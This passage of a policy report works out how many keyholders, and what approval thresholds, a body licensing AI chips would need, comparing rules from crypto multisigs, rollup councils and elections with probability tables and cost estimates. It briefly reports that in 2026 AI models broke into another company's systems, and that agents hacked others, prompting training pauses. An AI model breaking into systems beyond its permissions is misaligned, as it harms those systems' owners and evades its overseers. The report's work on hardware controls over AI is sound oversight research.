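A minimum m has the opposite gap, because it leaves n open. Microsoft's *Security domain* recommends a quorum of at least three for its key-storage service, so that the keys don't depend on one person who might leave or turn malicious. But an attacker is about 90 times as likely to succeed when three signatures out of ten are enough as when three out of three are required.

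The models favour 3-of-5 over 2-of-3, even if the two extra keyholders are fairly poor. Suppose A, B and C each have a chance p of compromise, and D and E each have a chance x. Moving to 3-of-5 helps when exactly two of the first three are compromised and D and E are both sound. It hurts when exactly one of the first three is compromised and D and E both are too. Comparing the two probabilities gives a simple condition for adding D and E:

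(x/(1 − x))² < p/(1 − p)

With p at 5%, D and E reduce the risk of a wrongful licence as long as x is below about 19%. The same formula works for absence. If A, B and C are each absent 10% of the time, D and E can each be absent up to 25% of the time and still help. However, if D and E always fail together, the square disappears from the formula and x must be below p. Two extra keyholders from the same office therefore have to be at least as trustworthy as the first three.

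### Half, a majority or three quarters

SEAL's *Secure Multisig Best Practices*, by engn33r, Piña and colleagues, calls for at least three signers, a threshold of 50%, and seven or more signers for anything worth over $1 million. But SEAL's *Planning & Classification*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, gives 3-of-5 as the standard for allocating capital with $1 million to $10 million at stake. The difference suggests that these numbers are matters of judgement.

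Dubai's cryptocurrency regulator, VARA, expects m to be more than half of n for high-value operations. This excludes 2-of-4, which SEAL allows. With a strict majority, any two quorums share at least one keyholder. For licences, this matters mainly if the body must keep a shared total within a cap.

Whether a simple majority is enough depends on the chance of compromise and on how much worse a wrongful licence is than a stoppage. The ranges below show when a simple majority minimises expected loss, assuming a 10% chance of absence and independent failures.

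| Rule | Cost ratios at which it is best if p is 5% | Cost ratios at which it is best if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.2 to 34 | 0.06 to 1.3 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.38 to 65 | 0.03 to 0.55 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.7 to 122 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
| 5-of-9 | 1.4 to 232 | 0.005 to 0.10 |

In a quiet year, a majority threshold is sensible for a wide range of assumptions about the harm from a stoppage and from a wrongful licence. If a state targets the keyholders and each has a 30% chance of giving in to the pressure that year, a majority is too low for any of the larger bodies unless a stoppage would do more harm than a wrongful licence.

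Rollup councils use a higher threshold. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires at least eight participants and 75% approval before a rollup can reach "Stage 1", the middle of three grades. The smallest such council, 6-of-8, is best at the quiet-year rates only if a wrongful licence is between about 2,200 and 377,000 times as bad as a stoppage. With p at 30%, the range is 0.7 to 15.

The council can overrule a rollup's *proof system*, the software that checks whether the rollup's transactions are valid. L2BEAT's *Stages update* explains that the 75% threshold is meant to leave the proof system with at least "half" of the power. That reason has little to do with these rates.

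Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, tests the idea with a binomial model. Each council member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing the wrong thing and failing to sign the right one. A 4-of-7 council with full control fails 0.27% of the time. A 6-of-8 council that can only overrule the proof system fails if the proof system is wrong and three members are broken, or if six members are broken. With f as the chance that the proof system fails, the total is about

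0.0381 × f + 0.00002

The 6-of-8 arrangement is therefore better than the 4-of-7 one if f is below about 7%, and better than no council if f is above about 0.002%. Buterin warns that members can collude or fall to the same attack, so these figures make councils look better than they are.

The calculation also shows why a licensing body shouldn't simply copy 6-of-8. A rollup needs its council only when the proof system fails, so the 3.8% chance that too few members are available is multiplied by the small chance of such a failure. A licensing body needs its quorum in every renewal window, so with weekly licences and the same 10% rate of unavailability, 6-of-8 would miss about two renewals a year.

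### Never require everyone

SEAL advises against n-of-n because losing one key would lock the owner out permanently. L2BEAT adds another objection for councils that must act to prevent harm. If reversing a fraudulent withdrawal takes 13 of 13 members, a thief needs to bribe only one of them to do nothing.

Expected loss alone doesn't rule out unanimity (n-of-n). With three keyholders at the quiet-year rates, 3-of-3 is better than 2-of-3 once a wrongful licence is more than 34 times as bad as a stoppage. But a larger body can usually do better. A 4-of-5 rule has a 0.003% chance of a wrongful licence, compared with 0.013% for 3-of-3, and fewer than a third as many stoppages. Unanimity makes most sense when there are no other acceptable candidates, or when any one keyholder is supposed to be able to stop the chips, as in Buterin's "pause button".

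Elections have often used n-of-n because the cryptography is simpler. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira) describes how organisers then copy keys in case one is lost. If three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, any two of them hold all three keys. The rule is then 2-of-3 in practice, even if the official documents still say 3-of-3.

Another method is to give each key to a pair of trustees. With three pairs and all three keys required, an attacker must compromise at least one person in each pair, and licensing stops if both members of any pair are unavailable. At the illustrative rates, the chance of a wrongful licence is 0.09% and the chance of a stoppage is 3.0%. A plain 4-of-6 rule with the same six people lowers these to 0.009% and 1.6%. A licensing body should count everyone who holds a backup before it calculates these risks.

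### Who may hold a key

C4's standard requires more separation between keys at each level. The first level requires different devices. The second requires different locations, so that a fire or burglary doesn't stop the owner from spending. The third requires distinct operators or separate legal entities, so that one company's legal trouble doesn't freeze the funds. SEAL also recommends different makes of hardware and different software.

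A 3-of-5 body needs to keep its keys in at least three places, with no more than two keys in each. A rule that only requires "different locations" is too weak, because two locations satisfy it and one of them must hold at least three keys. A burglar there could get a quorum, and a fire there could leave too few keys to approve licences. Splitting the keys two, two and one avoids both problems. By the bloc rule, the same limit of two keys applies to each supplier, employer and government. Three hardware suppliers are enough to meet this limit, and a fourth adds much less than the third did.

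L2BEAT groups keys by the entity that holds them and counts the fewest entities that could reach the threshold. Ronin's 5-of-9 rule would have failed this test before anyone exploited it, because Sky Mavis held four keys and needed only one other entity to reach five.

The requirement for outsiders is stricter than it first looks. According to Base's *Security Council*, the members outside the company that runs the rollup must be numerous enough to block a decision. For 6-of-8, that means at least three, which leaves the company with at most five seats and no quorum of its own. The minimum number of outsiders is always n − m + 1:

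| Rule | Minimum number of outsiders | Share of the body |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 60% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 56% |
| 6-of-8 | 3 | 38% |
| 9-of-12 | 4 | 33% |

Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* puts the minimum share of outsiders at 26% of members. That figure works only with the 75% approval threshold. If a licensing body adopted the 26% minimum but approved licences by simple majority, insiders could approve them alone.

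Even with 6-of-8, the minimum leaves little margin. Suppose one organisation has five seats and a 2% chance of a break-in that compromises all five. The attacker then needs only one of the three outsiders, so the chance of a wrongful licence is about 0.29%, compared with about 0.0002% if the organisation had two seats. With five seats, the organisation could also block any decision. That may be tolerable for a rollup upgrade, since the old software keeps running, but for chip licences it would let one organisation stop the chips. Preventing this under 6-of-8 means giving no organisation more than two seats.

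In its version, SEAL asks for at least one additional *required* signer from outside. If that means one named person who must sign everything, that person can also block everything. Adding such a signer to 3-of-5 lowers the chance of a wrongful licence from 0.12% to 0.006% but raises the chance of a stoppage from 0.86% to 10.8%. L2BEAT's approach guarantees an outsider in every quorum without depending on any particular person.

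Keys held by different people may not be under independent control. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees were ordinary citizens who used devices and software the organisers gave them. Benaloh and colleagues report that the administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. Organisers have a motive to do this, because the public would probably blame them for a failed count more than it would blame a volunteer who lost a key. The Swiss Post voting system has a stronger arrangement, with four keys on machines running four different operating systems, but the teams running those machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post.

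### Drills and replacement

SEAL's *SFC*, a checklist for organisations with shared wallets, calls for a quarterly check that each signer still controls the right key, a quarterly test of whether enough signers can be reached, and an emergency drill at least once a year. C4's highest level requires a yearly rehearsal of what to do about a compromised key. New members of Optimism's council complete three rehearsals.

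Neither SEAL nor C4 gives data on how much this helps, but judging by the models, it can help a great deal. Suppose each key in a 3-of-5 scheme has a 4% chance per year of being lost without anyone noticing.

| Time since the last test | Chance that a given key is gone | Chance that fewer than three remain |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1% | 0.001% |
| One year | 4% | 0.06% |
| Five years | 18% | 4.7% |

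Weekly licensing serves as a drill only for the keyholders who sign. If A, B and C approve every licence because they answer fastest, nobody will know whether D and E still have working keys. The body should rotate the signers or ask all five to sign a test message.

Regular key replacement protects against thefts, as drills protect against losses. If each key has a 5% chance per year of an unnoticed theft, the chance that an attacker collects three of the five keys within five years is 8.0%. Replacing every key each year cuts that chance to 0.6%, because stolen keys no longer accumulate. Benaloh and colleagues recommend regularly refreshing the shares of a joint key for this reason. Replacement does not protect against a corrupt keyholder, who receives the new key.

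SEAL's deadline for removing people who leave is 48 to 72 hours for emergency wallets, seven days for other critical wallets and 14 days for the rest. Ronin's attacker used a permission that had not been needed for about three months. A chip whose keys are fixed in its circuitry would need spare keys or resharing to meet any of these deadlines.

Removing absent members can weaken the approval rule if m falls with n. Lewellen, writing for the security company OpenZeppelin, describes a module used by Optimism that lets inactive members be removed while keeping the 75% threshold, and considers this no reduction in security. But if a 10-of-13 council shrank to eight members, it would need only six signatures. An attacker with six keys could then gain control by keeping the five other members offline until they were removed. It would be safer to keep m fixed and appoint replacements.

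### What delays and limits can do

Trail of Bits argues that a shared wallet is still a single point of control. Once an attacker obtains the last required signature, they can immediately do anything the wallet can do. A higher m makes such an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't limit what a successful attacker can do.

A *timelock* holds an approved action for a set time, during which somebody can cancel it. In *Use Case Specific Requirements*, Patka, Arone and colleagues recommend a delay of seven to 14 days or more for software upgrades and 48 to 72 hours for significant operational changes. Without a delay, they write, the only defence is that enough signers are honest and careful at all times, which they call "a fragile assumption".

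A delay helps most when a common cause makes several keyholders fail together. With a beta factor of 10%, the chance of a wrongful licence is 0.59% under 3-of-5 and 0.50% if all five must sign. A delay that let an outside monitor catch four in five wrongful licences would reduce the 3-of-5 figure to 0.12%. This depends on the monitor not sharing the keyholders' weakness, and SEAL therefore wants somebody outside the organisation to run at least one alert channel. It also depends on somebody watching. Trail of Bits gives the example of Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project with a one-day timelock that nobody monitored and that didn't prevent a theft.

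Delays would cause little trouble for ordinary licences because everyone knows when the next renewal is due. Keyholders could sign on Monday for a licence that starts on Friday. Urgent requests are harder, and some organisations let extra signatures replace the wait. Taiko, one of the rollups in L2BEAT's review, needs five of nine signers for an upgrade that then faces a delay and a possible veto, and seven of nine for one that takes effect at once. SEAL suggests requiring two more signatures than the normal quorum to skip a delay. Ray and Saraswathi propose a similar trade-off, with thresholds that fall as the delays lengthen.

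Under Taiko's arrangement, a licensing body with nine keyholders would have a 0.09% chance of a stoppage in routine renewals. The 5.3% chance of not finding seven signers would affect only emergencies.

Limits on what signers can authorise reduce the harm term in the expected-loss formula. SEAL recommends dividing very valuable holdings among at least three wallets under different groups of signers, and accepts lower thresholds where software tightly restricts what signers can do. If a licence can cover at most a tenth of the chips, one wrongful licence does roughly a tenth of the harm, even when a common cause has compromised every keyholder. Something other than the quorum must enforce the limit, because an attacker who controls the quorum could otherwise sign ten licences. Petrie's cycle allowance similarly limits each licence's duration, provided the chip won't accept a large stockpile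 of licences.

If one group of keyholders is meant to check another, the two groups should have different members. In 2024, L2BEAT pointed out a flaw in Arbitrum, whose council of 12 could upgrade the rollup immediately with nine signatures, or after a delay of about 13 days with seven. Nine members were supposed to be able to stop a bad upgrade approved by seven, but both groups were drawn from the same 12 people, so if seven agreed on something, only five were left to oppose it. As Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* explains, the real threshold was seven. Token holders could choose a higher threshold, a longer delay or both, and 84% of the vote went to the higher threshold alone. That fixed the flaw, but nine members could still act with no delay.

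Custody practice also lets small groups halt or delay actions. On ZKsync, another rollup, three council members can freeze the system for 12 hours, according to ZK Nation's *Schedule 3 ZKsync Security Council*. Buterin would let any one member of a 6-of-8 council delay withdrawals by a week or two while the others organise. L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's council usually takes at least 24 hours to act because its members check proposals carefully, so L2BEAT recommends giving the power to make emergency pauses to someone who can act faster. It also recommends that each pause expire and that a waiting period follow before the next one, because a permanent pause would let a few people block access to everyone's money until their demands were met.

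A three-day pause on chip licence renewals would be safe if every chip always held at least a week's worth of licences, but Buterin's two-week pause would make chips stop working. A pause on changes to the keyholders or the signing software could safely last much longer.

L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposes a "walkaway test", under which a rollup's guarantees must hold even if its council never acts again. A critic replied that the test was too strict for Stage 1 and belonged in Stage 2. Chips that stop without a licence fail the test by design, unless they have something like flexHEG's baseline ruleset to fall back on. Security councils' high thresholds therefore suit a licensing body's rare decisions, such as replacing a keyholder or changing the software, better than its weekly renewals.

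## A worked choice of m and n for a licensing body

This example uses a hypothetical new body that licenses large AI clusters once a week. It has nine keyholders in three blocs of three, and each bloc answers to one major government or group of states. Every input is an assumption, because the records of other institutions are too sparse to provide real rates.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that somebody compromises a given keyholder during a year | 5% |
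| Chance that one event compromises a whole bloc during a year (*capture*) | 2% |
| Chance that a given keyholder is absent from a weekly renewal | 10% |
| Links between failures | None, apart from capture |

In the earlier tables, the 5% chance of a keyholder being compromised covered a single renewal window. Here it covers a year, because at 5% a week the body would lose a keyholder about every two weeks. The calculation treats any two compromises in the same year as overlapping, which somewhat overstates the risk.

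### Why m has to be five

The body should survive the capture of one bloc plus one more traitor. It should also keep working if one bloc refuses to sign and one more keyholder is absent. In the bloc rule, g is then 3, and t and a are both 1:

3 + 1 < m ≤ 9 − 3 − 1

Only m = 5 fits. If m were 4, a government that controlled one bloc could license whatever it liked by bribing one keyholder outside the bloc. If m were 6, a bloc's refusal would leave exactly six keyholders to approve a licence, and one illness among them would block it. Even m = 5 leaves no margin, because two corrupt keyholders outside a captured bloc could help it approve any licence, and two absences during a bloc's refusal would block one.

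The chance of a wrongful licence depends mostly on how many blocs somebody captures.

| Blocs captured in a year | Chance | Chance that the attacker then has five keys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 0.003% |
| One | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Two or three | 0.12% | 100% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.31% a year. Well over half of that comes from the middle row, in which a captured bloc needs any two of the other six keyholders.

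### Counting blocs as well as keyholders

A *nested rule* applies one threshold inside another. In this design, a bloc approves a licence when two of its three keyholders sign, and the licence takes effect when two blocs have approved it. Four signatures are enough only if two come from each of two blocs.

An attacker controls a bloc's approval after capturing the bloc or compromising two of its keyholders separately. The chance of that is

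b = 0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³) = 0.0271

and the attacker needs two blocs out of three:

W = 3b² − 2b³ = 0.0022, or 0.22%

The nested rule does better than 5-of-9 because it leaves an attacker who has captured one bloc fewer ways to complete a quorum. Under 5-of-9, the attacker can add any of the 15 possible pairs among the remaining six keyholders. Under the nested rule, both members of the pair must come from the same bloc, which leaves six pairs.

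The last column below assumes that one bloc refuses to sign, so that the other six keyholders have to manage without it.

| Rule | Wrongful licence in a year | Missed renewal from absence alone | Missed renewal while one bloc refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-9 | 1.7% | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 11% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.13% | 0.83% | 47% |
| Nested | 0.22% | 0.23% | 5.5% |

Ordinary absences cause more trouble under the nested rule, because four badly placed absences can block a licence, while 5-of-9 still works with any four people absent. A boycott causes more trouble under 5-of-9, for the same reason as with capture.

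These figures also give a rough comparison of the rules' expected losses, with harm counted in missed weeks and boycotts left out. Five signatures are better than four if a wrongful licence does more harm than about three missed weeks. The nested rule is better than 5-of-9 if that harm exceeds about 78 missed weeks, and 6-of-9 is better than the nested rule only if it exceeds about 370, or seven years of stopped chips.

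### The assumption that changes the answer

Each row below changes or adds one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | 5-of-9 | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| Individual compromise falls to 1% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Individual compromise rises to 30% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Capture falls to 0.1% per bloc | 0.013% | 0.020% |
| Capture rises to 10% per bloc | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| A 1% chance that two blocs conspire | 1.3% | 1.2% |
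| A 1% chance that a supplier's flaw exposes two keyholders in each of two blocs | 0.58% | 1.2% |

The individual rate strongly affects the size of the risk, but it hardly affects the choice between these two rules, because it would have to exceed about 18% before 5-of-9 became safer. The choice depends more on capture. If each bloc's yearly chance of capture is below about 0.22%, 5-of-9 is safer, and above that the nested rule is safer. Nobody could measure a rate like that, so the designer would have to judge whether capture is a realistic danger, and it seems to be one when governments are involved.

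If two blocs conspire, the choice of rule is almost irrelevant, because their six keyholders are a quorum under either rule. Each percentage point added to the probability of such a conspiracy therefore adds nearly a full point to the yearly risk. Raising m to 7 would prevent two blocs from forming a quorum but would let any single bloc stop the chips. Protecting against both dangers takes at least four blocs. With four blocs of three, for example, m could be 8.

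The supplier row worries me most about the nested rule, because the flaw affects keys in more than one bloc. Four keys satisfy the nested rule if two come from each of two blocs, while 5-of-9 would still require a fifth. A 0.13% yearly chance of the supplier's flaw is enough to cancel the nested rule's advantage. A designer who has checked suppliers and administrators as carefully as nationalities might reasonably choose the nested rule. Otherwise 5-of-9 looks like the better starting point, since it depends less on having drawn the blocs correctly.

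### Fifty-two renewals a year

A small chance per renewal adds up quickly. Under a 3-of-5 rule with 10% absence, the chance of missing a given renewal is 0.86%. If each week is independent, the chance of at least one missed renewal in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0086)⁵² = 36%

For 5-of-9 it is 4.5%, which is a better argument for nine keyholders than anything in the single-round figures.

A grace period can make a missed renewal harmless. With one week of grace, the chips stop only if the keyholders miss two renewals in a row. How much this helps depends on how long absences last. In the "brief" columns below, each week's absences are independent of the last week's. In the "long" columns, an absent keyholder has a 75% chance of still being absent a week later, so absences last four weeks on average. In both cases, an average of 10% of keyholders are away at any given time.

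| Grace period | 3-of-5, brief | 3-of-5, long | 5-of-9, brief | 5-of-9, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 21% | 4.5% | 3% |
| One week | 0.37% | 10% | 0.004% | 0.9% |
| Two weeks | 0.003% | 5% | under 0.0001% | 0.3% |

One week of grace nearly eliminates stoppages when absences are brief, but when absences are long it only halves them for 3-of-5. Long absences look better in the top row because the missed weeks bunch together in fewer years. A body choosing between a second week of grace and a trained deputy for each keyholder should first find out how long its members' absences last.

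A grace period helps much less against a boycott, because a bloc can keep refusing for as long as its government likes. Suppose one bloc refuses for a year, the other keyholders' absences are brief, and the chips have a week of grace. The chance that the chips stop at some point is about 46% under 5-of-9 and 14% under the nested rule.

Grace periods and long licences also protect against broken connections. Petrie recommends licences lasting days, so operators have time to restore communications by another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the data centre.

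The drawback is that chips take longer to stop. With weekly licences and a week of grace, they could run for up to two weeks after the keyholders decided to withhold approval. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems. If a licensing body ordered a pause of that length, the pause might end before the last chips had stopped.

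The right licence period may change with experience. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the first versions of a chip's rules might last only a month, so that makers can fix bugs quickly, and that later versions could last longer. The periods might have to shrink again if AI development became very fast. Licences could also start short and lengthen, but a new body's software and keyholders would both be untested. Short licences would limit the damage from early mistakes but create more chances for an early stoppage, so a body that starts with them needs its deputies in place from the first week.

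### Three signatures every week

The same arithmetic is hard on the three-of-three pause scheme. It comes from Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the *d/acc* essay. Assume that each of the three international bodies is very reliable and fails to sign only 1% of the time. The chance that all three sign every week for a year is

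0.99^(3 × 52) = 0.99¹⁵⁶ = 21%

So there is a 79% chance of at least one missed week. For that chance to fall to 5%, each body could miss only about one week in 58 years. A one-week grace period would reduce it from 79% to 4.3% if the failures were brief. Letting any two of the three bodies sign would reduce it from 79% to 1.5% without a grace period.

A supporter can reply that easy blocking is the purpose of the scheme, because an alarmed body might act too late if it first had to persuade another. Buterin even counts the nuisance of weekly signatures as an advantage, because it would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar view, that giving every major party a veto is justified because AI development could affect everybody's survival.

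Demand for a pause has grown since Buterin wrote. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development.

The reply justifies giving each body the power to stop the chips, but not stopping them whenever a body has a server fault. Requiring two of the three bodies to approve each renewal, while letting any one of them order a pause, would preserve the veto and avoid most accidental stops. Frequent accidental stops would also weaken the veto. After a few false alarms, the bodies would probably automate their signatures or the chip owners would demand an exemption, and either change would make a real pause harder.

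Pausing by withholding a signature has one advantage over pausing by order, though. Someone who wanted to prevent a pause could arrest a body's officials or cut off their communications. That attack would keep the chips running if a pause needs an active order, but would stop them if renewal needs all three signatures. The better arrangement depends on whether a silent body is more likely to be under attack or to have merely had a fault. At a failure rate of 1% a week, it would usually be a fault, so a workable compromise might be a week of grace, which treats one missed week as a fault and two in a row as an alarm.

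The veto is also easier to defend if it covers only some chips. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be more practical if designers could separate chips used for research from those that run finished products, since the product chips could fall back on a baseline set of permitted work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise proposes halting dangerous advances while existing applications keep running. A 79% chance each year of a missed signature might be tolerable if it stopped only frontier training, but not if it also stopped chips that hospitals and banks depend on.

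### Renewing, revoking and changing the rules

So far one threshold has applied to every decision, but the nine keyholders would make several kinds, and a mistake in each would do a different kind of harm.

| Decision | Possible threshold in the nine-keyholder design |
|---|---|
| Renew a licence | Five of nine |
| Hold a renewal for a week | Any three, from at least two blocs |
| Revoke a licence | Fewer than five agree to renew it |
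| Replace a keyholder or change the rules | Seven of nine, after a month's notice |

The body can revoke a licence only by letting it expire, which takes five refusals under 5-of-9. A keyholder who discovers that a licensee is breaking the rules therefore has to convince four colleagues to refuse the next renewal, which may be due the following morning.

A temporary hold gives keyholders time. Requiring two blocs to agree to it prevents a captured bloc from using it alone, and the grace period keeps the chips running during the hold. After the week ends, five signatures renew the licence as usual. A hold protects against a deceived quorum but not a corrupt one, whose members can ignore the objection and sign, because the chip counts signatures and does not check for holds.

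Some revocations should be easy to agree on. Aarne and Petrie discuss a government that secretly diverts chips and claims to have lost them. Refusing licences for the missing chips would restore some confidence, and a government that had told the truth would lose nothing. This works only if each licence names a device. Buterin's signatures cover every device at once, so his scheme can't revoke one owner's licence without revoking everybody's. That protects against favouritism but rules out targeted revocation, so a designer has to give up one or the other.

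For rule changes, m = 7 means that every quorum contains at least one keyholder from each bloc, because any two blocs together have only six members. The yearly chance that an attacker controls seven keys is about 0.018%, or one-seventeenth of the 5-of-9 figure. Any bloc can veto a change, and absences alone would prevent a vote 5.3% of the time. The body can tolerate both because the old rules stay in force and it can vote again the next week.

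One drawback of the veto is that the bloc least worried about AI can block any tightening of the rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that adding parties makes this worse, because the most risk-tolerant member of a larger group is usually more tolerant than that of a smaller one. A body could require seven votes to loosen a rule and only five to tighten one, but people will disagree about whether a change loosens or tightens the rules. For example, a limit on one type of chip counts as tightening, but it may also cripple the only state that uses that type.

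The second risk is that a bloc could prevent the replacement of dead or departed keyholders until the body could no longer gather five signatures. The body can avoid this by approving a deputy for every seat while all nine keyholders are still present.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each party's key in a device that stamps a serial number on everything it signs, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting extensions of a chip's rules. The details need more research. In a licensing body, a gap in these numbers could expose a wrongful licence if somebody regularly compares the keyholders' records.

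### Who chooses the keyholders

The design assumes a 2% chance of capture. That makes sense if a government would have to threaten or deceive its three keyholders. But if the government appoints them and can dismiss them, it can tell them what to sign. Aarne and Petrie observe in a footnote that a state with several votes would have an incentive to force its representatives to vote together.

The 2% then stands for the chance that the government itself wants a forbidden licence. If that chance is 20% a year for each of three governments, and they decide independently, the yearly risk is about 11.7% under 5-of-9 and 11.0% under the nested rule. Almost all of that risk comes from years in which two governments both want a forbidden licence. The bloc rule should therefore group keyholders by who has the power to appoint, pay and dismiss them, even when they have different passports and employers.

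Term lengths also affect how quickly an appointer can replace keyholders. If one office fills every seat, and keyholders serve three-year terms with three leaving each year, the office will have named six of the nine within two years. With nine-year terms and one keyholder leaving each year, it needs five years to name a quorum, and an election may change the office's leadership in that time. If the terms are also non-renewable, no keyholder has to please anyone to be reappointed. But a bad appointment then lasts nine years, so the body needs a procedure, outside the appointer's control, for removing keyholders for misconduct.

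Each bloc could also nominate, say, three people for a vacancy and let the other two blocs pick one. This would make it harder to install a loyalist, but the other blocs would have a motive to pick the weakest candidate, so nominees would have to pass a security and competence check first.

Smaller states could share the third bloc. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them might act as a single approver, and that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A company that makes or owns the chips has an interest in every renewal, so I would not give it a vote, or would at least count it in the same bloc as the government that regulates it.

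Proposals in Washington put the power in fewer hands. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. In this report's terms, that is a 1-of-1 rule with one appointer. It would be faster than waiting for five signatures. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A body of nine would also have to settle the last two questions, because keyholders with no agreed test for refusing a licence will adopt the test of whoever appointed them.

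### What it would cost to stop the chips

Nobody has switched off a large share of the world's AI chips, so any estimate of the cost of a missed week has to rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $163 million a week. The yearly cost would be $7 billion if the computing equipment lasted seven years and $13 billion if it lasted three.

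Hardly any of this cost goes away when the chips stop. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about power use and prices, electricity costs about $590 million a year, 7% of the total. Most of the rest pays for equipment the owner has already bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

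Market prices point to a similar scale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing, or about $290 million a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Malik's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) gives estimates of lost revenue from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. At $100,000 a minute, a week of lost revenue comes to about $1 billion.

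If we also assume that the body licensed 20 gigawatts of chips, these numbers mean a missed week would waste about $3.3 billion of capacity. In the earlier comparison, the nested rule became better than 5-of-9 when a wrongful licence did as much harm as 78 missed weeks, or about $250 billion. People who think a forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe will put the harm far above that. For someone who expects it mainly to give one company an unfair lead, 5-of-9 is probably enough.

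Idle capacity may overstate the harm of a short stop in training. Analysys Mason (2026) notes that a training job interrupted by a power failure can typically resume from its latest saved checkpoint, so it may lose only seconds or minutes of computing. A week-long licence stoppage would also waste that week's computing time, but the finished work would survive. AI data centres are also less reliable than their owners planned, so for some of them one more lost week would be a minor problem. One person involved in financing them told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time, which is equivalent to losing ten weeks a year.

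The training pauses of 2026 are the nearest thing to a trial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, after which its largest planned run remained on hold. The company says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Nolan reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies chose the timing and scope themselves, and Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The pauses therefore suggest that a leading company can survive a few weeks without its biggest training runs, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a week in which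 its models stop answering customers.

That second kind of stoppage could do far more damage than idling the chips, because it would harm everyone who had built AI into their work. It would also be politically damaging. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that a brief shutoff of leading American models increased Europe's appetite for AI of its own. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ones without the controls. Each accidental stoppage would strengthen the case for making such chips, which would need no signatures whatever the values of m and n.
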